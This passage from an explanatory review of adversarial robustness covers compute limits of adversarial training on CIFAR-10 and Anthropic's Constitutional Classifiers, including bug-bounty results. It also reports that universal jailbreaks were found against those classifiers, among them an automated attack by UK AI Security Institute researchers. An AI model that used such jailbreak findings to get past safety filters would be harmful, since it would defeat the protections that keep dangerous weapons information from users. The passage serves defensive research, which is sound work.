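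The prospects beyond that are poor. The usual method runs a ten-step attack on every training picture, so each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, the team's estimate of human performance on these pictures. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading GPUs. The best network used a little over 10²¹ operations. By the team's method, training a 7-billion-weight Llama language model on a trillion tokens took about 4 × 10²², so human-level robustness on these tiny pictures would take about 25 million times as much computation as training that model.

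The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude from networks that shared one architecture and had at most 316 million weights. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands for brute force to look practical.

### When the attacked picture no longer shows its label

The human figure comes from a small study in which three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best network. If people would have recognised all 7,371 other attacked pictures, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. That implies an accuracy of about 64% on the pictures that fooled the network. They did about 25 points better on the unaltered versions.

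Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four viewers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. Most of these had become ambiguous. In 39% of them, the attack led most viewers to the same wrong answer as the network. The official score counts all 727 as failures.

Excluding the invalid pictures raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for humans to 96.46%. This gives some support to Fort's complaint that benchmarks count altered pictures unfairly, although the fairer score also makes adversarial training look better.

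The human estimate doesn't measure how well people resist attack, because the team designed the pictures to fool the network. They acknowledge that attacks aimed at people might give a different result. The three viewers also knew the research well. Still, the network scored about 17 points lower than the viewers on valid pictures, which gives a fair idea of how much a better method could gain on this test.

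Progress on the benchmark has since almost stopped, and the same network still led RobustBench in April 2026. Researchers have applied adversarial training to larger data sets and images, such as for the encoders trained on captioned web images, but CIFAR-10 remains unsolved.

These results don't fit either side's account very well. More computation has steadily improved robustness, as Sutton would expect, but too slowly to solve the problem on its own. Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient training methods and better architectures, and these could come from biological mechanisms or from ordinary engineering.

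### The text defence to beat

For text, the best-documented competitor is a set of filters from Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained separate language models to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, the "constitution", and had a model generate training examples from it. The output classifier scores an answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop the chatbot before it finishes. The filters mainly targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

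The team worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. They invited 405 people to look for one and offered up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But that prototype refused far too many harmless requests.

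A more practical version of the classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of real user traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty eventually found one universal jailbreak.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the computation the system needs. They had one classifier read the request and answer together, because a classifier that sees only the answer can miss harm that the request makes clear. They then put a linear probe in front of it. The probe reads hidden states that the chatbot has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, they calculate that a probe would need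 about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

The probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier. The final score for those exchanges is

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Combining the two works well because they tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares four versions. A serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

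| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious breaches found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

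The final version adds less than 1% to the cost of running the chatbot, if the earlier system in this table cost about as much as the one Sharma and colleagues reported. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the chatbot to answer all eight questions in half as much detail as an unprotected model.

The evidence for the low cost is stronger than the evidence for greater robustness. At the earlier system's breach rate, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 serious breaches in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The versions also protected different chatbots, and the rewards and questions changed between tests. The drop in refusals is modest compared with the 0.073% in the table, though it looks large compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported.

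All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside their bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute later described an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack set off the classifiers many times during its search, so the researchers recommend watching for patterns across requests as well as judging each one. Anthropic concedes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

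*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, reported that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences it examined.

A new method for text therefore has to withstand skilled attackers who keep changing their approach, while refusing perhaps one real request in 2,000 and adding very little computation. SmoothLLM needs far too much computation to meet this standard because it generates many answers to each prompt, and it also loses some accuracy on ordinary prompts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Constitutional Classifiers cover only a narrow range of dangerous subjects and need training data for each. A method that protected against every kind of misuse could justify more computation, but no brain-inspired defence has yet been shown to do this.

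### The case for cheap additions

The arguments about hardware and Sutton's lesson count mainly against rebuilding frontier models to resemble brains. Most of the defences tested in vision are much smaller changes. V1-like filters are ordinary convolutions, which GPUs handle very well, and adding random noise takes almost no computation. A penalty based on brain recordings applies only during training, so it doesn't slow the finished model. SpikingBrain converted an existing model with a small fraction of the usual data, which suggests that even changing the architecture need not mean starting again.

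Adversarial training takes so much computation that small gains from other methods are valuable. As a rule of thumb, each extra point of robust accuracy takes about twice the computation, so a method that added three points would cut the computation needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about eight. In a simulation by Mineault and colleagues, matching a robust teacher added one point to adversarial training. If a real brain could provide the same gain, it would cut the computation by about half. By this argument, a biological mechanism would be useful if it added even a little to adversarial training, whether or not it explained human vision or outperformed adversarial training on its own.

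Extra training compute is also less of an obstacle for images than for text. In a model like LLaVA, the vision encoder has about 300 million weights and the language model has 7 billion. A developer could use several times more compute to train the encoder without adding much to the total, provided that the language model could still use the encoder's output.

This argument is economically sound, but it depends on a gain that nobody has demonstrated. Most teams compared their mechanisms only with undefended networks, and the multi-resolution ensemble lost most of its apparent advantage under adaptive attack.

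The low cost of retraining an encoder favours adversarial training as much as it favours biologically inspired methods, because a developer who can afford one can usually afford the other.

A fair trial would give two encoders the same total computation. One would use all of it for adversarial training, and the other would use part of it for the biological mechanism. The trial would then test both against attacks designed with full knowledge of how they work.
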